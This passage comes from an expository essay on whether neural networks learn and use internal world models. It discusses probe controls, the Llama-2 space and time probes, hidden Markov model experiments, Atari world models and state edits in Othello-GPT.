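If a readout is exact, the encoded state must change correctly from one token to the next, so checking those changes adds no evidence that the network updates the state it encodes. For example, if a probe gives the right room after every history, its reading must go up by one with each R, because the readings before and after are both right. The same is true of beliefs that match the ideal observer's after every token.

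Whether a network updates its state correctly becomes a separate question when the readout makes mistakes, or when an experimenter puts the network into a state that its history did not produce. The network that updates a stored room and the one that recounts all the tokens at every step may make identical predictions until someone intervenes. After one R, both encode room 1. If we change the encoded room to 2 and then supply another R, the network that updates its stored room encodes room 3, while the one that recounts encodes room 2, the walker's true position.

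Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a demanding version of this test. They simulated two discs bouncing off each other and the walls of a square, and trained a recurrent network with a 192-number internal state to predict the discs' motion from noisy measurements. They then changed the internal state once, as if one component of a disc's velocity had been different, and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further observations or corrections. The simulator let them calculate what should have happened after the change.

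Before testing any edit, they gave the network the altered measurements as ordinary input. It predicted the altered motion well, so a later failure could not simply mean that the network was unable to represent that future. They then tried making the edit along different numbers of directions in the internal state. One and two were too few, and four was the smallest number tried that worked. They calculated the edit with a linear formula from the discs' current state and the desired change in velocity, without using the internal state that the altered measurements would have produced.

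Liu and Chen fixed this procedure and applied it to three newly trained networks. The table gives the share of test cases that met all their criteria.

| New network | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network fell short on the cases without a collision, but two successes out of three met the standard the researchers had set in advance. They also tried leaving the internal state alone, changing the wrong disc, making the edit at the wrong time, and adding a random change of the same size. None produced the intended result, and the random change failed in all three networks.

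The same edits could also be combined. Liu and Chen had fitted the formula only to changes in one velocity component. When they used it to change both components of the same disc, the median success rate was 90.1%, although the networks had never trained on such double changes.

An experiment on position shows why the comparisons are needed. The researchers shifted one coordinate of a disc by up to 0.20 and applied the corresponding edit. The predicted motion met the basic accuracy standard in all three networks, but it also did so with no edit and with a random edit, so meeting the standard was not evidence that the position edit worked. The predictions probably passed without the correct edit because a small shift in position can stay small for many steps, while a change in velocity carries a disc further from its original path with every step.

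Liu and Chen trained the tested networks on examples of altered motion as well as on ordinary trajectories. The velocity result therefore shows that a network can continue correctly from an edited state, but not that it would learn to do so from ordinary trajectories alone. The discs also follow deterministic rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can update an uncertain belief about random events.

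### Where the edit goes

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the edit through the network. One step later, only 0.8% to 13.7% of its effect, measured by squared size, remained in the original four directions, so those directions are not a self-contained store for velocity.

Correct updating requires some movement. A change in a disc's velocity now changes its position at the next step, and a collision can then affect the other disc too. Chen and Liu used the network's local response to small changes to calculate how the four directions should move as the network ran. These moving directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the effect after one step, and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve.

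They also replaced the actual effect at a later step with the calculated one and restarted the prediction. In nine networks, this typically preserved between 74% and 103% of the edit's improvement in accuracy. A value above 100% means that the restarted prediction came closer to the intended future than the prediction with the actual effect did. The LSTM, a different recurrent architecture, gave similar results, although the researchers built its initial edit using the internal state that the altered measurements would have produced.

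An edit that works at one moment may therefore need different directions at another, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor or steer such a network. Liu and Chen found that the same four directions remained usable when they made the edit up to two steps earlier or later, but the network did not compute its predictions within a fixed four-dimensional space.

### Can the state and its dynamics be tested separately?

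Li and colleagues leave out actions and transitions because they want a minimal definition, and these experiments give good reason for that choice. Checking an update requires reading the state before and after it. Liu and Chen could use the network's own predicted positions and velocities, but researchers studying a language model usually have to find a readout first. Applying the minimal definition provides that readout, which they can then use to test updates.

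Testing encoding and updating separately can also show where a network goes wrong. The Manhattan transformer nearly always encoded the right intersection, and its impossible routes arose when that encoding weakened. If the definition of a learned state required correct updating, we might report only that the network has no world model and overlook a map that works most of the time.

A state can be enough to predict the next token without being enough to compute the next state. In the original four rooms, knowing only whether the walker is in room 0 is enough to forecast the next token. But if the walker is in another room and the token is R, we can't work out whether it moves to room 0, because R leads there only from room 3. The full room number can always be updated from its current value and the new token. Researchers call a state with this property *closed*. Chen and Liu also treat sufficiency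 for prediction and closure as separate properties, and they do not claim to have found a small closed state in their networks.

The milder, belief-based version of the dynamical view fits Li and colleagues' definition with little change. Their world W may include both the walker and the sounds so far, so the modelling function can return an ideal observer's belief about the room instead of the room itself. Shai and colleagues' linear regression then serves as the readout. The experimenter still has to decide whether Bayes' rule counts as a simple function, though a person can describe it.

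Adding the effects of actions is a larger change, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the network is for. A network that counts all the moves again each time may correctly predict the result of any sequence of Rs and Ls, so a player could use it to plan a route to the bell. But changing the encoded room and having the network continue from there requires a network that updates its stored state.

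## Does a readable state show that the network learned it?

A successful readout does not show that training put the state into the network, because the probe might succeed for other reasons.

| Why the probe might succeed anyway | Example in a world of rooms | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The input already gives the state | On an endless line, the position is a weighted sum of the tokens | Fit the same kind of probe to the raw input |
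| The architecture exposes the state without training | Neurons with random weights happen to combine the moves usefully | Fit the probe to an untrained copy of the network |
| The probe memorises or computes the state | The probe has separate weights for every history | Make the probe learn random labels |

### Random labels for the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the *control task*, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

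*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons did about as well on the real labels, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This larger probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words. With its hidden layer cut to ten neurons, it still scored 97.2% on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

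A linear probe on the lookup table for the four rooms, which has one neuron per history, has zero selectivity because it can learn random room labels as easily as the real ones.

Some researchers doubt that the probe is always responsible for a high control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to extract parts of speech and scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones, although its other tests suggested that the method itself contributes little. A random label still depends on the word, and activations usually encode which word the network has just received. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control is an odd task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

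The control also has to test for the shortcut the experimenter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position.

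### An untrained network can pass

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function of the input computes it. Despite the name, this condition doesn't require training, so an untrained network can meet it.

In the same walks of two moves, with 1 for R and −1 for L, no linear function of the input gives the cosine of the walker's position on the circle. We can add a layer of neurons that each output a weighted sum of the moves if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron with weights 1 and 1 outputs 2 after R R and 0 after the other walks. A neuron with weights −1 and −1 outputs 2 after L L and 0 after the others. The cosine is 1 minus the sum of the two outputs, so a linear readout of the layer gives it. Random weights usually work too if there are a few more neurons.

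Li and colleagues suggest a control for such cases, following Hewitt and Liang. The experimenter replaces the first part of the network, f₁, with a random function from the input to the same space of activations and fits a new readout g′. If no simple g′ satisfies

g′ ∘ f_random = g ∘ f₁

then f₁ probably does something nontrivial. An untrained copy of the network is a natural choice for the random function. On two-move walks it would match the trained network, and we would learn nothing about training. On longer walks the random neurons soon run out. The straightforward way to fit every walk of 20 moves takes about one neuron per walk, or a million neurons, so a linear readout from a small trained network would be much better evidence.

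### Geography from counting words

A sophisticated-looking state can also be present in the data from the start. Li and colleagues' main example is word co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe summarise these counts in a few hundred numbers per word. Some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to gender, or to the relation between a country and its capital. A standard matrix decomposition of the counts gives nearly the same structure, which suggests that the structure comes from the data rather than the learning algorithm.

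A full table of counts has a column for every word in the vocabulary, so a linear function with one weight per column could fit almost any property. It is more interesting that geography and social relations remain when the table is compressed to the few directions that vary most.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Their association is approximately

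log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

which is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts. Suppose that for two months this depends only on the time between them. In a table of associations between the months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. The principal directions of any such table are sine and cosine waves. If the slowest waves are the strongest, as they are for the months, the two main directions place the months on a circle, just as we placed the four rooms on one.

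Dates and places also produce slow waves, although they do not wrap around like the months. A weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from them. In an idealised version with evenly spaced words, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error with r directions falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for dates and 2 for places. Halving this bound takes twice as many directions for dates and four times as many for places.

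They also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the counts for English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words follow the seasons. For example, "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. The season affects which words people write, so the counts contain information about the season. Explaining the circle by these statistics is therefore not an alternative to explaining it by a hidden state of the world.

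### One number at a time

Li and colleagues' other example comes from physics. A system's state consists of n numbers and changes by a smooth, fixed rule, while an observer records only one number at each step. Floris Takens published a theorem around 1980 that a window of 2n + 1 successive observations is generally enough to reconstruct the state. More exactly, the possible windows form a smoothly deformed copy of the possible states, with one window for each state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, so five successive readings of a suitable quantity are generally enough.

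A similar thing can happen in the four rooms. Suppose the walker always goes up and the bell rings whenever it enters room 0. One sound shows only whether the walker is in room 0, but the last four sounds always contain exactly one bell, and its position gives the room. If we found the ring of rooms inside a network trained on these sounds, that ring would already have been in every window of four sounds.

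Takens's theorem is a limited objection because it applies only to systems without randomness, and the copy it guarantees can be heavily distorted. The window may therefore determine the state without any linear function of the window giving it. In that case, a network that makes the state linearly readable has done more than copy its input. But a researcher who claims only that the activations form a deformed copy of the system has to show that the raw observations don't already form one.

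### A map of the world in Llama-2

The best-known case where this matters is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). The study ran names through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date from them. The table gives the results for the largest model on names not used to fit the probes. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

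| Data | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, year of release | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Because the test names were new, the probe could not have succeeded by memorising where each place is. More flexible probes did almost no better. Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that the network might encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then produce a good map by learning coordinates for each country, and the geography would be in the probe rather than the network.

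Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe typically put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network itself encodes the coordinates.

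They did not report results for an untrained network or for word vectors on the same names. Li and colleagues therefore say that more work is needed before anyone can call this world model learned. Barenholtz did much of that work in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), using the same places and historical figures. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe.

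| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Order within countries, correlation | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token before any processing | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Average for the true country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 |

Word vectors explain about half the variation, without any network processing the name. Knowing only each place's country and always guessing that country's average position would beat Llama-2, as the last row shows. A high R² on a world map is therefore poor evidence of a detailed map.

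Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which do not confuse places that share a name. On the names these vectors cover, they scored 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2. For year of death, they scored 0.80, compared with 0.82. This comparison favours the article vectors, because someone has already identified the right place or person for each one. Llama-2's median error in location was also much smaller, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km.

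One of Barenholtz's results supports Gurnee and Tegmark more than his summary suggests. He removed the part of the activations that a place's country could linearly predict and fitted a new probe to the rest. This probe ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 encodes some geography within countries, and GloVe's word vectors don't linearly predict most of it.

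But this geography may not form a single map. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, the probes did worse than guessing the average position, whichever representation they used. Unlike most missing countries, a missing continent has few or no neighbours in that data.

The network's input is only a place name, without any co-occurrence statistics. The letters of "Lagos" don't indicate that it is in Nigeria, so Llama-2 must have acquired that fact in training. The word vectors also acquired their geographic information from text. Barenholtz's comparison therefore shows that much of what a probe finds could come from a much simpler kind of learning, not that training contributed nothing.

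### Four hidden states, before and after training

To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, we need a world simple enough that we can compute exact answers, and both a trained and an untrained version of the network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides these. It is a small, single-author preprint that first appeared in May 2026 and was later revised.

He used hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. The rules for moving between states were the same in every version, but the symbols revealed more about the state in some versions than in others. In the easy version, three of the states each emitted one particular symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emitted any symbol more than 25% of the time. He trained 15 small transformers, five on each of three versions, until their predictions were almost as good as an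 ideal observer's.

Linear probes then recovered the ideal observer's belief with an R² of 0.925 in the easy version, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one. For comparison, X also fitted probes to untrained copies of the networks and to a list of the last four symbols. For a second test, he sorted the activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a state. He then counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The errors in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical.

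| Error (lower is better) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief* | | | |
| Trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.00294 |
| Untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.00293 |
| Last four symbols | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.00040 |
| *Transitions* | | | |
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

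Training made no reliable difference to how well a probe could recover beliefs, and the last four symbols predicted them better than the trained network did at every level. An untrained transformer still passes on the latest symbol and mixes in earlier ones, and a probe can give each a weight. In this world the state changes every few steps, so old evidence soon stops mattering and recent symbols almost determine the belief. When each symbol carries little evidence, as in the hard version, adding up the symbols' contributions probably comes close to Bayes' rule. The result need not apply to Shai and colleagues' fractal, since their regression error fell during training.

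For transitions, the effect of training depended on the difficulty of the version. In the easy version, the untrained network did about as well as the trained one. In the hard version, both did no better than random labels. Training helped only in the medium version, where it lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.221, with a reduction in all five pairs of networks. X added this comparison after seeing his main results, so it needs repeating. Clustering the last four symbols did worse than random labels, even though a probe could read the belief from them.

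He also intervened on the trained networks. In *state forcing*, he replaced the activations at one position with their average for a chosen state and compared the network's forecast with that state's symbol probabilities.

| Error of the forecast for the chosen state | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Average activations for that state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
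| Average activations for a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the right state worked. In the hard version, the choice of state made almost no difference. An average may be unlike any activations the network normally produces, so X also swapped activations between real sequences. The forecast changed more when the swapped activations came from a different state than when they came from the same state. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one.

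In the easy version, the untrained network already separated the states about as well as the trained one, so training explains little of the clustering. Yet the trained network's forecasts depended on the clusters in the right way. Training may have contributed mainly to the later part of the network, f₂, which turns the activations into a forecast. Tests of whether a state is readable would not detect this contribution.

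The experiment used two-layer networks in an artificial world, with five runs per level. Repeating it with different transition probabilities produced the same decline from easy to hard levels, but the repeat did not include a new comparison with untrained networks. The results provide little evidence about large language models, but they show that a probe can reach an R² above 0.9 even when training has no detectable effect on what it finds.

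### The state is on the screen

In video games, the input problem is more obvious. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two systems that learn to predict the next frame of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each frame into 16 tokens and predicts new tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. Zhang compared the two systems with raw pixels, an untrained model and shuffled labels, but reports the scores only for Breakout.

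| Linear probe on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

A probe reads the paddle and the score essentially as well from the raw pixels as from the trained systems, so neither is learned in Li and colleagues' sense. They are also hardly latent, because they are visible on the screen. They are not emergent because both systems also produce the next frame, and a similar probe could read the paddle and the score from that frame.

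The pixel baseline for the ball is doubtful, which weakens the apparent evidence that training helped. On a black screen showing only a ball, a linear function can find the ball's horizontal position by weighting each pixel by its column. Breakout's bricks and paddle complicate this, but a score of −1.31 is much worse than always guessing the average position. The probe must have fitted accidental patterns in its training frames. Zhang used the same penalty on large weights for every representation, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark tuned theirs for each one. A better-tuned probe might find the ball in the pixels or in the untrained model. This matters even more for Pong, where the background is plainer and the trained systems scored highest. In their best layers, they scored 0.97 or more for the ball's horizontal and vertical position, according to Zhang's summary.

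In IRIS, most of what a probe can read about the ball comes from the tokenizer, which turns frames into tokens. A probe on the tokenizer scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the transformer scored only slightly higher, at 0.85.

Zhang also pushed the transformer's activations along the directions that the probes had found. The further he pushed, the more the predictions changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. But this doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved as intended, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The ball's velocity would be a more telling target, because no single frame shows it. The input baseline would then need several frames, because the difference between two positions gives the velocity.

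### Equally simple, in spaces of different size

All these comparisons require an equally simple function of the input, which is hard to define when the spaces differ in size. A linear readout of one coordinate has 4,096 weights for Llama-2-7B and 300 for GloVe. One remedy is to compress the larger space. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2's activations to 300 numbers, the R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, so the extra weights explain little of Llama-2's lead over GloVe.

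Extra neurons alone can't give the activations an advantage over the raw input. If the activations were a linear function of the input, every linear readout from them would also be a linear function of the input, however many neurons there were. Extra neurons help only because they respond nonlinearly, as in the two-move example. An untrained network of the same design has the same number of neurons and the same kind of nonlinearity, so it is a fairer comparison than the raw input.

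Even so, equal scores can hide a difference. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights.

| Linear probe on | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Probe accuracy is barely higher on the second layer than on the untrained layers. But random labels are much harder to memorise from the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words there. The same could be true of X's belief probes, but he did not measure their selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, so that a probe is penalised for its complexity as well as its errors. This avoids having to tune the probe until it is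 selective.

No single comparison can determine whether the network learned the state, but an experimenter can at least fit probes to the input, the untrained network and the trained network with equal care, and publish all three scores together.

### If the state was there already

A world model that isn't learned in Li and colleagues' sense can still be useful. Someone who wants to monitor where IRIS places the paddle can use the readout, wherever the information came from. But the experimenter can't cite the readout as evidence that the network learned the state during training.

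Failing the condition also doesn't show that the network merely copied its input. A network might compute the walker's position on an endless line in some elaborate way, even though a weighted sum of the tokens would give the same answer. And the easy version of X's experiment suggests that a network can start out with a usable encoding and learn only what to do with it. To find out whether it has learned this, we have to change the encoded state and see how the output changes.

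## Does the network use the state it encodes? The case of Othello

The best-studied attempt to change an encoded state used Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced the network in *Emergent World Representations*. Three of the six authors, Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the commuting-diagram definition of a world model.

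### Sixty squares and no board

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. For example, if black has a disc on D4 and white has discs on B4 and C4, black can play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. A disc can change colour many times, so its present colour depends on much of the game so far.

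Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per token at each layer. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network receives only the list of moves, with no information about which squares are neighbours or which discs are black. The latent state is the contents of every square and whose turn it is.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 80% of 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which the moves were legal but otherwise random. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% of the time for the synthetic one, compared with 93.29% before training.

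To rule out memorisation, they trained another version of the network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. In games that did begin with C5, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues fitted a probe for each square to predict whether it was empty, black or white. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

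| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network's score is about what a probe would get if it identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random. A linear function of the moves is enough to identify those squares. On average over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, so the probe would be wrong on half of those, or about 27% of the board. The untrained network therefore preserves which squares the players have used, but almost nothing about the colours. With a two-layer probe, training makes a large difference.

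Linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the encoding was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this result to the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. On the network trained on synthetic games, linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, up from at most 75.0% with the old labels.

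The two results are consistent. Let m be 1 for a disc labelled mine and −1 for one labelled yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, just as none gave the cosine of the walker's position after two moves. A two-layer probe can compute the product, so it could recover black and white.

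The relative code also suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. A network that encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours" can use the same test for a legal move on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, read only one player's moves and switch players every turn.

Their comparison with an untrained network is less convincing. The probe on that network scored about 35%, but always answering "empty" would score about 47%, so the probe was probably poorly fitted. A better baseline in the same study, which always chooses the most common state of each square at each move number, scores 61.8%.

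The network also needs less computation to tell whether a square is empty than whether it holds the current player's piece. In the first layer, attention heads copy earlier moves into the current token's activations, and the direction for "empty" points almost opposite to this copied information. After those heads, a linear probe separates empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time. By the 2025 definition, the empty squares are readable but not learned, because a linear function of the input also identifies them. Piece colours depend on combinations of moves, and the network gets them right only in later layers.

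A probe can miss a state because the experimenter specified it in the wrong form. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem because they don't use labels. They break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compares the two methods on Othello-GPT and finds that autoencoders separate features more robustly, whereas linear probes mainly detect features that help classification.

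### Changing one disc

To find out whether the encoded board affects the network's moves, Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave the network part of a game, chose a square, and changed the activations until the two-layer probe reported the other colour there. They used gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, but adjusted the activations x instead of any weights:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers then checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

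Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler edit. They changed the activations by adding a fixed vector in the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square.

| Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, flip a disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, flip a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
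| Added vector, flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added vector, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the whole list was right in at least 94% of cases. Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports nearly perfect results.

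No legal game leads to the boards in the second row, so the network could not have memorised what to play on them. The vector edits also show that the new legal moves don't come from the edit itself. The vector for "make E6 mine" is the same in every game, but the moves that become legal depend on the other squares, so the network must work them out from the rest of the encoded board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the synthetic version, the squares that affected this probability were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares affected it too, as one would expect if the network predicts the moves of skilled players. Both versions use the encoded board, but the championship version's predictions also depend on strategy.

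### Why one layer is not enough

These edits have to be made at several layers to work. Li, Hopkins and colleagues got their best results by editing the last token's activations at layer 4 and every layer after it. In one of their examples, the probe's output was the new colour right after the first edit but the original colour one layer later. After they repeated the edit at further layers, the original colour stopped coming back.

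As in the four rooms, later layers can probably rebuild the original state from the unedited earlier tokens. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit enough layers. They suggest another possible explanation, that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disturbance to an earlier part. Starting the edits too late probably fails because the network has already computed many of the legal moves by then.

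The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allows a series of edits at different cuts, but such a series supports a weaker claim than a successful edit at one cut. If we change the board only at the last token of layer 4, the readout there gives the altered board, but the moves may still follow the original, so that copy of the board does not determine the moves by itself. The series of edits shows that the network relies on the board, which it stores and recomputes in several places.

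The network relies on the board less late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that made the legal moves possible.

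Late in the game there are few empty squares, and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough to predict legal moves. But edits to the encoded board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have several ways of finding legal moves, one of which uses the encoded board. It could also start with a simple prediction and correct it from the encoded board in later layers.

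### A bag of heuristics

The edits don't show how the network works out the board. A person would replay the game, flipping discs after each move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps. But Othello-GPT has eight layers and can't use a finished board as the input to its next calculation.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 et al., 2024) presents evidence that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just taken A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", as if the move had captured that row. This is often correct, but when the move captured discs in another direction and left B4 or C4 with the other colour, the encoding is wrong for a few layers, until other rules outweigh this one.

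The second half of the network uses the board to work out legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. jylin04 and colleagues found 610 neurons that each respond almost exactly when any pattern in a particular set is present. Across three of the layers, the neurons of this kind that correspond to a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. In the final layer, switching off such neurons instead raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15% on average.

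The network also has neurons that respond mainly to the move number. These may help because corners and edges are seldom legal early in the game.

Half of this analysis supports a world model, although people often cite it as evidence against one. A neuron that detects "two of yours, then one of mine" responds to a fact about the board, which fits the finding that edits to the encoded board change the moves. The analysis does cast doubt on the idea that the network calculates the board by one short, general procedure, but this evidence is preliminary. jylin04 and colleagues call their work an interim report, trace only one colour rule in detail, and cannot exclude a compact procedure that operates alongside the rules.

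### The same game, learned from different players

The compression and distinction tests that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2024 give very different results for the two versions of Othello-GPT.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

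The researchers also repeated their detour experiment, replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones. The table gives the share of games in which every move was legal.

| Network | No detours | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When each detour was the legal move that the network ranked lowest, the version trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of games at the highest detour rate, but the version trained on championship games completed none.

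Li, Hopkins and colleagues had already found that the championship version's top move was illegal about 500 times as often as the other version's, and that the two-layer probe made over five times as many errors on the championship version. Vafa and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say that older tests rate the two versions alike. The new tests rank the versions in the same order, but they make the difference much harder to overlook.

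The perfect score without detours reflects only one game, which was legal. Taxi routes have different origins and destinations, but every Othello game starts from the same position, so a network that always plays its most likely move repeats the same game. At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour. If all of these were legal, only about a quarter of the games with detours were.

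The known error rate accounts for part of the collapse. If 5.17% of moves are illegal, independently of each other, only about 4% of 60-move games are legal throughout, close to the 5% in the table for a detour rate of 10%. But at a detour rate of 50%, the network chooses only about 30 moves, so the same error rate would leave about 20% of games legal, and the table shows 1%. Random moves lead to positions that strong players seldom reach, and the championship version does much worse there.

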